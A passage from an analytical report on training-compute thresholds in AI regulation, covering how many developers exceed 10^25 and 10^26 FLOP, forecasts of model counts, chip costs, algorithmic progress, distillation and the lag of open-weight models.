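Providers can follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk, but providers can sign the code whatever the size of their models. More than two dozen companies had signed by August 2025, most of them far too small to have trained anything near 10^25 FLOP. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, one of the largest developers, refused to sign, though it had certainly crossed the threshold with Llama 3.1 405B. The number of signatories is therefore higher than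 the number of developers above 10^25 FLOP, even though it excludes Meta.

### Who entered and who stopped

The rise from three developers to thirteen overstates how many companies are still training models at this scale, because a cumulative count includes developers that have stopped. Three developers announced a model above 10^25 in 2023, eleven did in 2024, and seven are known to have done so in 2025: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Huawei and Alibaba. Meta is among the seven only because of Llama 4 Behemoth, which it was still training when Epoch compiled the list.

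Six developers from the 2024 group (Inflection, Aramco, NVIDIA, Mistral, ByteDance and Zhipu) have no later model with an estimate above the threshold. Some may have trained later models above it without disclosing enough for an estimate. For example, Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, has no compute figure.

Zhipu stopped making models above the threshold for a while, but it kept making better ones. Epoch estimates that GLM-4-Plus, from August 2024, was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and that three of the company's models from the second half of 2025 each used only 4.4 × 10^24, about an eighth as much. The last of these, GLM-4.7, still scores well above GPT-4o on Epoch's capability index.

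The drop from eleven to seven doesn't show that the thresholds reduced the number of developers. Twelve of the thirteen developers had crossed 10^25 before the EU's extra duties began in August 2025, and California's law didn't begin until January 2026. Missing estimates could also explain part of the drop. The earlier rise is likewise poor evidence that duties don't deter entry, because most of the entrants crossed 10^25 before any European duties began.

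The group above 10^25 has also spread beyond the United States. Seven of the thirteen developers are American, four are Chinese, one is French and one is Saudi. Every developer with an estimate above 10^26 is American, so an American licensing requirement at that level could have covered all the developers known to be above it at the end of 2025. No single country has jurisdiction over all thirteen unless they all sell there.

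### The number near the top

The number of developers close to the largest training run has not followed the number above 10^25. A frontier-connected threshold at one tenth of the largest run would have moved as follows:

| Date | Largest run with an estimate (FLOP) | One tenth of it | Developers at or above one tenth | Developers above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 5.0 × 10^24 | at least 3 | 3 |
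| End of 2024 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 5.0 × 10^24 | at least 12 | 11 |
| End of 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 5.0 × 10^25 | about 5 | at least 13 |

No model announced in 2024 has a training compute estimate above that of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so many developers came within a factor of ten of the largest run. Alibaba was the twelfth, with a model at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. In 2025 the largest run grew tenfold, and only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI remained within a factor of ten of it. These are also the five leading developers whose use of computing power Epoch AI tracks.

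The count of five is approximate. Google and Meta qualify on estimates almost exactly at the threshold, 5.0 and 5.2 × 10^25. Zhipu would also qualify if Epoch had underestimated GLM-4-Plus by 40 percent, but an error of that size would not bring the count close to thirteen.

Epoch AI's "frontier model" label can't show whether the group at the top is growing, because it is defined by rank, which fixes the number of places. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* applied the label to models that were in the top ten by training compute when they were released. By October 2026, Epoch AI had narrowed it to the top five.

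Compute is also only a stand-in for capability, which the Epoch Capabilities Index measures more directly by combining scores from many benchmarks. GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023. The second-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months.

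Among models released by mid-June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 both scored about 161 points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored about 155. The top score has been rising by 14 points a year, so that gap equals five or six months of progress. Models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and xAI scored between 149 and 153, roughly seven to eleven months behind. The uncertainty ranges for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap.

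Two, four or nine developers could build a model near the best in mid-2026, depending on how close a developer must be to count. If each made one critical attempt with an independent 2 percent chance of disaster, the combined risk would be about 4 percent for two developers and 17 percent for nine. Neither compute threshold is a good cut-off. xAI has the largest known training run but scored lowest of the nine, while DeepSeek scored slightly higher with a model whose training compute Epoch estimates at just below 10^25 FLOP.

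## How many will be above a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper and budgets grow?

By the end of 2028, more than a hundred AI models will probably have passed 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, though the forecasts behind that figure have so far been too high. The models will likely come from a few dozen developers. The number above a fixed threshold rises as computing gets cheaper and developers spend more, and at the frontier, higher spending has mattered more than cheaper computing.

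### The price of crossing a threshold

The H100, the NVIDIA chip on which buyers spent most in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, one chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour. A run of 10^25 operations therefore takes

10^25 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

At a rent of $2 an hour, that comes to about $14 million. A run of 10^26 operations costs ten times as much, about $140 million. These prices cover only the final training run, not staff, data, experiments or failed runs.

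Two dollars an hour was a realistic rent for an H100 in 2025, but it looks low for late 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows H100 contract prices falling from $2.70–3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 to $1.45–1.95 in October 2025, then rising to $2.10–2.70 by April 2026. On-demand H100s were sold out from February. By mid-October, customers were paying $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

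NVIDIA's newer B200 is about 2.25 times as fast, but it costs more to rent. SemiAnalysis put the rental price at $3.68 an hour in April 2026. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found a median advertised price of $5.45 in November for the newest generation of chips, which includes the B200. The median had been $2.12 two years earlier, although the mix of chips on offer may have changed.

| Chip and hourly rent | Final run of 10^25 FLOP | Final run of 10^26 FLOP |
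|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.00 | $14 million | $140 million |
| H100 at $2.74 (October 2026) | $19 million | $190 million |
| B200 at $3.68 (April 2026) | $11 million | $110 million |
| B200 at $5.45 (November 2026) | $17 million | $170 million |

Renting enough chips to cross either threshold probably cost at least as much in late 2026 as it had a year earlier. In October 2025, when H100s rented for about $1.70 an hour on contract, a 10^25 FLOP training run on them cost about $12 million. Rents may fall again soon. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply.

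Purchase prices show a clearer trend. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 percent more computing performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, but performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

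If rents follow the same trend from now on, and a 10^25 run costs $14 million at the end of 2026 (midway between the two B200 figures above), prices would fall like this:

| End of | Final run of 10^25 FLOP | Final run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $14 million | $140 million |
| 2027 | $9.4 million | $94 million |
| 2028 | $6.3 million | $63 million |
| 2030 | $2.8 million | $28 million |

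In 2030, the 10^26 run would cost $41 million at the slow end of Epoch's range and $18 million at the fast end.

Some developers pay much less for computing than others. Google and Amazon design their own chips and buy them from manufacturing partners, whose margins are lower than NVIDIA's. Epoch estimates that Google's TPU v6e gives almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100 at Google's own cost, which an outside customer would not get. A newcomer that bought H100s instead of renting them would need about 2,900 to finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in 100 days. At $26,000 each, the chips alone would cost $75 million, though the developer could reuse them.

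Budgets have grown much faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI estimates that training costs at the frontier grow 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 49 percent yearly gain from better chips gives a factor of about 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch measures. A developer that never spends more than $14 million on a run could reach 10^25 today, but would have to wait almost six years for chips to become cheap enough to reach 10^26. A developer that keeps up with the fivefold trend would go from 10^25 to 10^26 in 17 months.

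### Starting from the total supply of compute

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning published one of the two main forecasts, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, in April 2025. They estimate how much computing the world will devote to AI, then work out how many models of each size it could train.

Kumar and Manning first project the total compute used for AI, including training, research and serving users. They combine a growth rate of 3.4-fold a year, from a forecast by Romeo Dean of the AI 2027 project, with one of 6.3-fold, from the growth in training compute between 2017 and 2023. They give Dean's figure three times the weight of the historical one, which produces a median of 4.1-fold a year, and acknowledge that the weights are subjective.

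Next, they assign 40 percent of the total to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, serving users and other work. This split is also uncertain, since another published estimate of the training share is 90 percent in 2025 and 70 percent from 2026.

The forecast then sets the share of each year's training compute that goes into the single largest run. In past years this share ranged from 46 percent, for GPT-3 in 2020, to about 10 percent in 2024. The forecast draws each year's share at random from between 5 and 50 percent, with a median of about 16 percent.

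The last step spreads the training compute over models of different sizes. Kumar and Manning found that the data for 2017 to 2023 fit a simple rule:

A(m) = m^k

Here m is the size of a model as a fraction of the year's largest run, and A(m) is the share of all training compute that goes to models of that size or smaller. The exponent k was always close to 1. If k is 1, models smaller than a tenth of the largest run together get a tenth of the compute, and the other 90 percent goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. Kumar and Manning ran a simulation a thousand times. Each run draws random model sizes from each size band until the band's compute is used up, then counts the models above each threshold. The medians are below, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

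| End of | Total above 10^25 | Total above 10^26 | New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The total number of models above each fixed threshold rises by a larger amount each year. The last column, which uses a frontier-connected threshold of one tenth of the largest training run, barely changes.

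The forecast number of models near the frontier stays nearly constant because of how it is calculated. If total training compute doubles and the largest run takes the same share of it, every model doubles in size and the number near the frontier stays the same. That number changes when the largest run's share changes. In an example from the paper, a share of 5 percent leaves room for about 56 models within a factor of ten of the largest, and a share of 50 percent leaves room for about 5. Kumar and Manning draw the share from the same range every year, so their steady median of 14 to 16 is close to an assumption and is not much evidence that the actual number will stay level.

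Kumar and Manning tested their method by using it to "predict" model counts for 2020 to 2023. All 24 actual counts fell within the 90 percent intervals, including the four models above 10^25 in 2023. But this is a weak test, because they had used data from the same years to set the forecast's ranges. Some of the intervals are also very wide. For models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2021, the interval was 5 to 34, the median was 9 and the actual number was 19.

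The totals for 2028 depend heavily on the assumptions. Weighting the two growth rates equally raises the median number of models above 10^25 FLOP from 165 to 195. Using the higher published estimate of the training share raises it to 221. Correcting for small models missing from the data has the largest effect. The data come from Epoch AI's database of "notable" models, which must be highly cited, expensive, widely used, state of the art or historically significant. Models far below the frontier often are none of these. Correcting for this by giving smaller models a larger share of the compute, with k between 0.5 and 0.7, raises the median to 359. The results printed for a milder correction, with k between 0.7 and 0.9, are probably a mistake, because they are identical to the results for the higher training share.

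On the other hand, the growth rate may be too high. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock of chips grows at about the same rate, AI developers' compute can grow 4.1-fold a year only if they use a larger share of the stock each year. Over four years that share would have to grow about sevenfold, which is possible only if it started below 14 percent.

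### Starting from the largest training run

Epoch AI published the other main forecast in May 2025. It uses the same database, so the two forecasts share that database's gaps, but it starts from the leading developer's spending.

Epoch calculates the compute of each year's largest training run by multiplying the cost of the largest training cluster by performance per dollar and the length of the run. It also projects how many notable models developers will release and assigns each one a size, as a fraction of the largest run, based on the spread of sizes since 2010. A separate assumption sets how many of these models come within a factor of ten of the largest run so far.

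The median forecast continues past trends. The largest cluster, which cost about $3 billion at the start of 2025, costs $200 billion in 2030. Epoch also built a low and a high scenario by changing three of the inputs:

| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
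| Total above 10^26 at the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 at the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the low scenario, AI progress disappoints investors and only one or two developers keep spending at the top level. Even then, the number of models above 10^26 grows sixfold in three years, because once ordinary models can pass a fixed threshold, the count can keep rising even if the largest runs stop growing.

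Epoch calculates that training all the models in its high scenario would take about 700 gigawatts in 2030, but most projections put the power available for all AI work that year at around 100. Epoch calls this plausible but unlikely. It had already cut the largest cluster from $2 trillion to $1 trillion, and the median one from $300 billion to $200 billion, because its first versions needed too much power.

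Cheaper chips make little difference to these totals. When Epoch varied each input between its lowest and highest plausible values, hardware price-performance and the length of training runs mattered least. The plausible values for investment in 2030 differ by a factor of about 300, compared with 3 to 10 for price-performance and training time. By 2030, the number of models released and their distribution by size matter more than investment. Epoch assumed that performance per dollar would grow 30 percent a year and has since measured 49 percent, but given this low sensitivity, the error probably matters little.

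Epoch tested its method more fairly than Kumar and Manning tested theirs, because it withheld the later data. Using only data up to 2022, Epoch predicted how many new models would pass each of four high thresholds in 2024, and was off by five models on average. With data up to 2019, before GPT-3, it was off by 8.5. But Epoch tested a simplified version that extrapolated training compute directly, so the test did not cover the assumptions about investment.

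Neither forecast includes any effect of regulation on the number of models. If the rules discouraged some developers from crossing a threshold, the real totals would be lower. Kumar and Manning also point out that the number of models subject to a given law could be higher or lower than the total. The European rules would not cover a model sold only in China, but they might cover a company that substantially modifies another developer's model.

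### How the forecasts have done so far

Kumar and Manning's forecast and Epoch's forecast were both higher than the number of models anyone can confirm. At the end of 2025, at least 36 models were known or estimated to be above 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning had forecast 45, with a range of 32 to 64, so the known total was near the bottom of their range. Above 10^26 FLOP, they had forecast 7 models and Epoch about 10, but the known total was 3 or 4.

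The gap between the forecasts and the actual count seems to have grown in 2026. Even counting the dozen or so leading models that lack compute figures, only around 48 models were above 10^25 by August, slightly below Kumar and Manning's range of 51 to 119 for the end of the year. The count above 10^26 would be about 15 or 16 if all of the added models had passed that threshold too, which is unlikely. For the end of the year, Kumar and Manning forecast 24 and Epoch forecast about 30. Epoch's low scenario of about 10 looks closer to what has happened so far.

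The number of models close to the largest run is also lower than Kumar and Manning expected. They forecast that 14 new models in 2025 would be within a factor of ten of the largest run, with a range of 7 to 25. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list and later estimates together include seven models from that year with at least a tenth of the compute of Grok 4, the largest known run: Grok 4, Grok-3, GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Behemoth. Sonnet 4 and Behemoth only just qualify. Others, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate and may also qualify. In Epoch's median scenario, this number grows by 11 percent a year to 11 in 2030, which implies six or seven in 2025 and is closer to the known count.

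Developers have probably trained models larger than Grok 4 without disclosing their size, which could account for much of the shortfall. Kumar and Manning expected two models to pass 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, though their range included zero. No model is known to have passed it.

Part of the shortfall may be real, because developers found better uses for their computing power than a larger final run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the big companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training methods. Grok 4's initial training used more data than any earlier model's, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about a sixth as much training compute as the older GPT-4.5. If better methods keep replacing larger runs, both forecasts will be too high even though AI keeps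 improving quickly.

Growth in the largest training runs could resume as new data centres open, but smaller developers can afford to cross the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP even if it doesn't. Even if the forecast is a year or two early, it still implies that more than a hundred models will pass that threshold by about 2030.

### From models to developers

The forecasts are for the number of models, and Epoch AI leaves the number of developers to future work. The easiest way to convert models to developers is to use the ratio from the mid-2025 list, in which 12 developers had made 33 models above 10^25, or 2.75 each. Dividing Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028 by 2.75 gives 60 developers above 10^25 (range 37 to 111) and 29 above 10^26 (range 16 to 54). Epoch's median forecast of 235 models above 10^26 at the start of 2030 would mean 85 developers.

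These numbers are probably too high, because the number of models per developer rises over time as developers already above the threshold release more models. It was 1.3 at the end of 2023, 2.1 a year later and 2.75 by mid-2025. Applying the 2023 ratio to the 36 models known at the end of 2025 gives 27 developers, about twice the actual 13.

A more realistic estimate uses the number of new developers per new model. During 2025, 13 more models passed 10^25 and two developers passed it for the first time, or one for every 6.5 models. If that rate continued, Kumar and Manning's median of 165 models at the end of 2028 would come from about 33 developers. At the rate of the first half of 2025, when there were ten new models and Huawei was the only new developer, the number would be about 26. Both totals include developers that have stopped training models of this size.

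The ratio could also fall. As 10^25 falls further below the largest training runs, crossing it takes less money, and many companies that have never trained a large model could afford the $6 million it would take in 2028. Many of them might train only one. These models are also the most likely to be missing from the forecasts. In 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 but considered only 156 of them notable. The figure of 60 developers is therefore a rough upper guess, and the true number could be higher if many small companies decide to train their own models.

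A ratio of 2.75 models per developer is too high for a threshold that developers have only just begun to cross. At the end of 2025, three models from two developers were known to be above 10^26, but dividing three by 2.75 would give only about one developer. The problem matters less once the leading companies have each released several models above the threshold.

The number of developers near the frontier is likely to grow much more slowly. The seven models from 2025 within a factor of ten of Grok 4 came from four developers, an average of 1.75 models each. At that ratio, Kumar and Manning's 14 to 16 models a year would mean eight or nine developers, and the 11 models in Epoch's median scenario for 2030 would mean about six. Epoch's high scenario, with 56 models near the top, would mean 32. If each developer independently had a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, the combined chance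 would be 11 percent for six developers and 48 percent for 32.

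## Can a developer match the frontier while staying below the threshold?

A developer can come within about a year of the best AI models using less than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the European threshold. OpenAI probably matched the frontier in 2025 with less than 10^26 FLOP, the usual American threshold. So even if few developers exceed a threshold, more may be able to build models at or near the frontier.

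The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual shortcut its training took

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the European threshold and about 3 percent of the American one, so the model falls below every general threshold in law. DeepSeek then trained it further to make R1, which reasons at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's total at 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Its guess for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 came close to matching, is 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

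*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. It counts the days between a closed model first reaching a given score and the release of the weights of an open model with the same score. R1 was 130 days behind and used perhaps a tenth of o1's training compute.

GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship when it came out in August 2025, yet Epoch AI speculatively estimates that it was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A company that had trained GPT-5 and nothing larger would have been at the frontier but outside California's law. According to Epoch's *AI software progress*, OpenAI had focused on the later stages of training a smaller model, and GPT-6 would probably use more compute again.

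A developer whose final training run is small may still have a large budget. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, which the European Commission doesn't count toward its threshold. The richest developers may therefore be the best placed to match the frontier while staying below a threshold.

### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods that let a model reach the same capability with less training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead, because much of the gain may come from better training data. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 after 1 ÷ log10(g) years.

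Estimates of g differ widely. The standard estimate, from Ho and colleagues (2024), is threefold a year, based on data from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale, estimates about sixfold a year by its main method.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at how fast later developers can reproduce an existing capability, which is what matters for a threshold. For each level of capability, it fits a trend line to the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. From 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year by the median trend and 60-fold by a weighted average. The forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200. After reviewing this literature, Epoch AI's Anson Ho settles on tenfold, with an 80 percent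 range of 2 to 50.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a 10^26 capability to need only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of Epoch AI's range | 2× | 40 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 25 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 15 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 12 months |
| MIRI's forecast | 20× | 9 months |
| High end of Epoch AI's range | 50× | 7 months |

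The ranges are wide because few models have both a known training compute and comparable scores. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that were the monthly trend, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12 a year, or more than 200 million. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

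The price of using AI has also fallen quickly, but the rate of that fall is not an estimate of g. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. These are costs of running finished models, and they reflect cheaper chips and stronger competition as well as better methods. A company can even lower them by using more training compute, if it trains a small model on much more data than usual. Cheap answers do help developers who want to learn from a rival's model.

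### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small developers may benefit much less from algorithmic progress than these averages suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and undid its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute it needed each time. Together, the improvements made it only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced.

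They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 compute budgets, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 percent of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Both help more at larger scale, so Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with the most compute have gained the most.

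This seems to matter mainly for developers far below the thresholds. A run of 10^25 FLOP uses nearly 800 times the compute at which the paper estimates the 3,360-fold gain, and all the leading developers already use Transformers. It would hurt a developer that stopped at 10^25 only if newer methods work much better at 10^26. The paper covers inventions only through 2023, so it can't show whether they do.

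The timetable in the table above may be unreliable because the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger models of one modern design appears to become 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but it has a constant twofold advantage, and so shows no progress, when compared with an ordinary Transformer. A fast rate in the past therefore doesn't guarantee that a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take only 10^25 in a year or two.

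The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the results depend on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Epoch also notes that models improved during the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

Inventing new methods may take more compute than copying them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A developer with little compute is therefore more likely to copy frontier methods than to invent them.

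### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and used 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Savings on current models are probably smaller. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold but not tenfold, while the savings on one narrow skill can be much larger.

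The amount of data involved is modest. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into other models, and MiniMax, one of three Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused of distilling its Claude models, may have obtained 100 billion. Even if the teacher had a trillion active parameters, which is an assumption, producing 100 billion tokens would take only

2 × 10^12 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

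or 2 percent of the European threshold. Training the teacher takes far more, but the European Commission does not add that to the student's total.

A distilled model usually performs worse than the model it learned from. On a hard science benchmark where R1 scored 71.5 percent, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 62.1 percent and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 33.8 percent. Distillation also requires access to a better model, so it can't by itself make a developer the leader, and the leaders can restrict it by keeping their best models private.

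People disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. American companies strengthened their defences against it in 2026, and some observers took the two-month lull in Chinese releases that followed as proof of dependence. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the columnist 佘 (2026) offers the strong model that Moonshot released in October as a counterexample. Moonshot attributes the gains of its earlier Kimi K3 to new architecture. The October release shows that the defences did not stop progress, but Moonshot could have collected American models' outputs before the defences took effect.

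### Building on published weights

A developer can also start from another company's published weights and avoid most of the training. Suppose a model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and a second company uses 10^24 to improve it. The second company's own computation is a tenth of the European threshold, yet its model is at least as good as the original.

Whether a law covers a company that builds on someone else's model depends on how the law counts compute. California's law adds the compute used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run, so it might cover a company whose own share was small. The European rules might cover the company if it substantially modifies the model.

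Relying on published weights increases the number of organisations that have a capable model more than the number that could build one. If the original developers stopped publishing weights, the companies relying on them would soon fall behind.

### Using more compute after training

A model can also improve its answers by working longer on each question, which doesn't add to its training compute. Ho and Berg (2025) estimate that reasoning raised early reasoning models' scores on some science and mathematics benchmarks as much as ten times the training compute would have. On those tests, a reasoning model trained with 10^25 FLOP could score about as well as an older kind of model trained with 10^26.

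All the leading developers now build reasoning models, so a smaller rival gains no special advantage from doing the same. These models also use extra computation for every answer, so a developer with few chips might match the frontier on a handful of hard problems but struggle to serve millions of users at that level. It would still need to train the model by trial and error to reason well, and Epoch AI doubts that distillation can fully replace that training.

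### The leading open-weight models of late 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in early December 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3 with 3 trillion parameters. On the index Raschka uses, it scored 337, compared with 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

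Other measures put the gap at between four and ten months:

| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, overall capability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

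The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI, which also found an average gap of 8 points on its capability index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The cybersecurity figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* finds a larger gap on private benchmarks, which suggests that some developers tune their models to public tests. Closed developers may also hold stronger models that they haven't released, in which case all of these estimates understate the lag.

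Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably above the European threshold, because Kimi K3 probably was, and probably below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. If it was trained on 30 trillion tokens, as assumed earlier, it would need 560 billion active parameters to reach 10^26. That is 19 percent of its total, and comparable models activate 4 to 9 percent. If both estimates are right, a developer three months from the frontier is covered in Europe but would not be covered by a law that applies only above 10^26.

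### Why the leaders may stay ahead

Better methods help the largest developers too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model a developer's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper hardware raises f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same spending also buys a better model each year (the performance effect), so a developer that spends more than its rivals stays ahead even as they reach its earlier capabilities.

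The growth rates already given allow a rough calculation of how far a follower trails the leader. Suppose everyone uses the same methods, which improve tenfold a year, and the leader also increases its training compute fivefold a year. Together, these improve the leader's models each year as much as 50 times the compute would with unchanged methods. A follower with 1/L of the leader's compute trails by log(L) ÷ log(50) years, which is 7 months if L is 10 and 14 months if L is 100. If the follower never exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the gap grows by about five months every year, or seven if methods improve only threefold a year.

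DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose training compute Epoch estimates at just below 10^25 FLOP, was seven to eleven months behind the frontier in mid-2026. In this calculation, that lag is consistent with a leader with 10 to 36 times as much compute.

Pilz and colleagues expect followers to catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as recognising handwritten digits, and when leaders publish their weights. Leaders that keep their best methods secret would pull further ahead. Epoch AI thinks developers with a tenth of the leaders' total compute probably can't make up for the shortfall, though a breakthrough could prove that wrong.

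For the argument about critical attempts, the access effect may matter more than who leads. If a system becomes dangerous at some absolute level of capability, the number of developers able to build one keeps rising even if only two or three are ever at the front. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to discover dangerous capabilities first, which leaves some time to prepare defences before others catch up, though the lags above suggest this would be months rather than years.

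### Is training compute still worth measuring?

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that current thresholds are shortsighted and will likely fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often beat much larger, older ones, and developers can improve a model without a larger training run by using better data, distillation or extra compute when the model runs.

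Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is an imperfect guide to risk. They defend it as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test, and because outsiders can check it.

Much of Hooker's criticism is compatible with that defence, since a filter doesn't have to measure risk precisely. If the filter catches a harmless model, later tests can clear the model. A dangerous model below the threshold is a worse problem because it may never reach those tests. The filter is best at catching the first model with a new capability, which is likely to come from a developer with a great deal of compute. GPT-5 suggests that even such a model might be below 10^26, however. The filter is much worse at catching models from developers who reproduce the capability a year later. The European Commission can classify a capable model below 10^25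 as a systemic risk, but only after somebody has noticed it.

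## Does the threshold have to keep moving, and in which direction?

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. More developers cross it each year as budgets grow and chips get cheaper, so a regulator who wants to cover only a few developers has to raise it. Better methods also reduce the compute needed to build a model of any given ability, so a regulator who wants to keep covering models of that ability has to lower it.

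Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said that developers had probably trained many models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities were possible with less compute. Out-Law reported his comments in early 2025 in *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI).

So far, the laws and bills lean towards raising the threshold. The clearest calls to lower it come from people who want to ban training above it.

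### How fast the two aims separate

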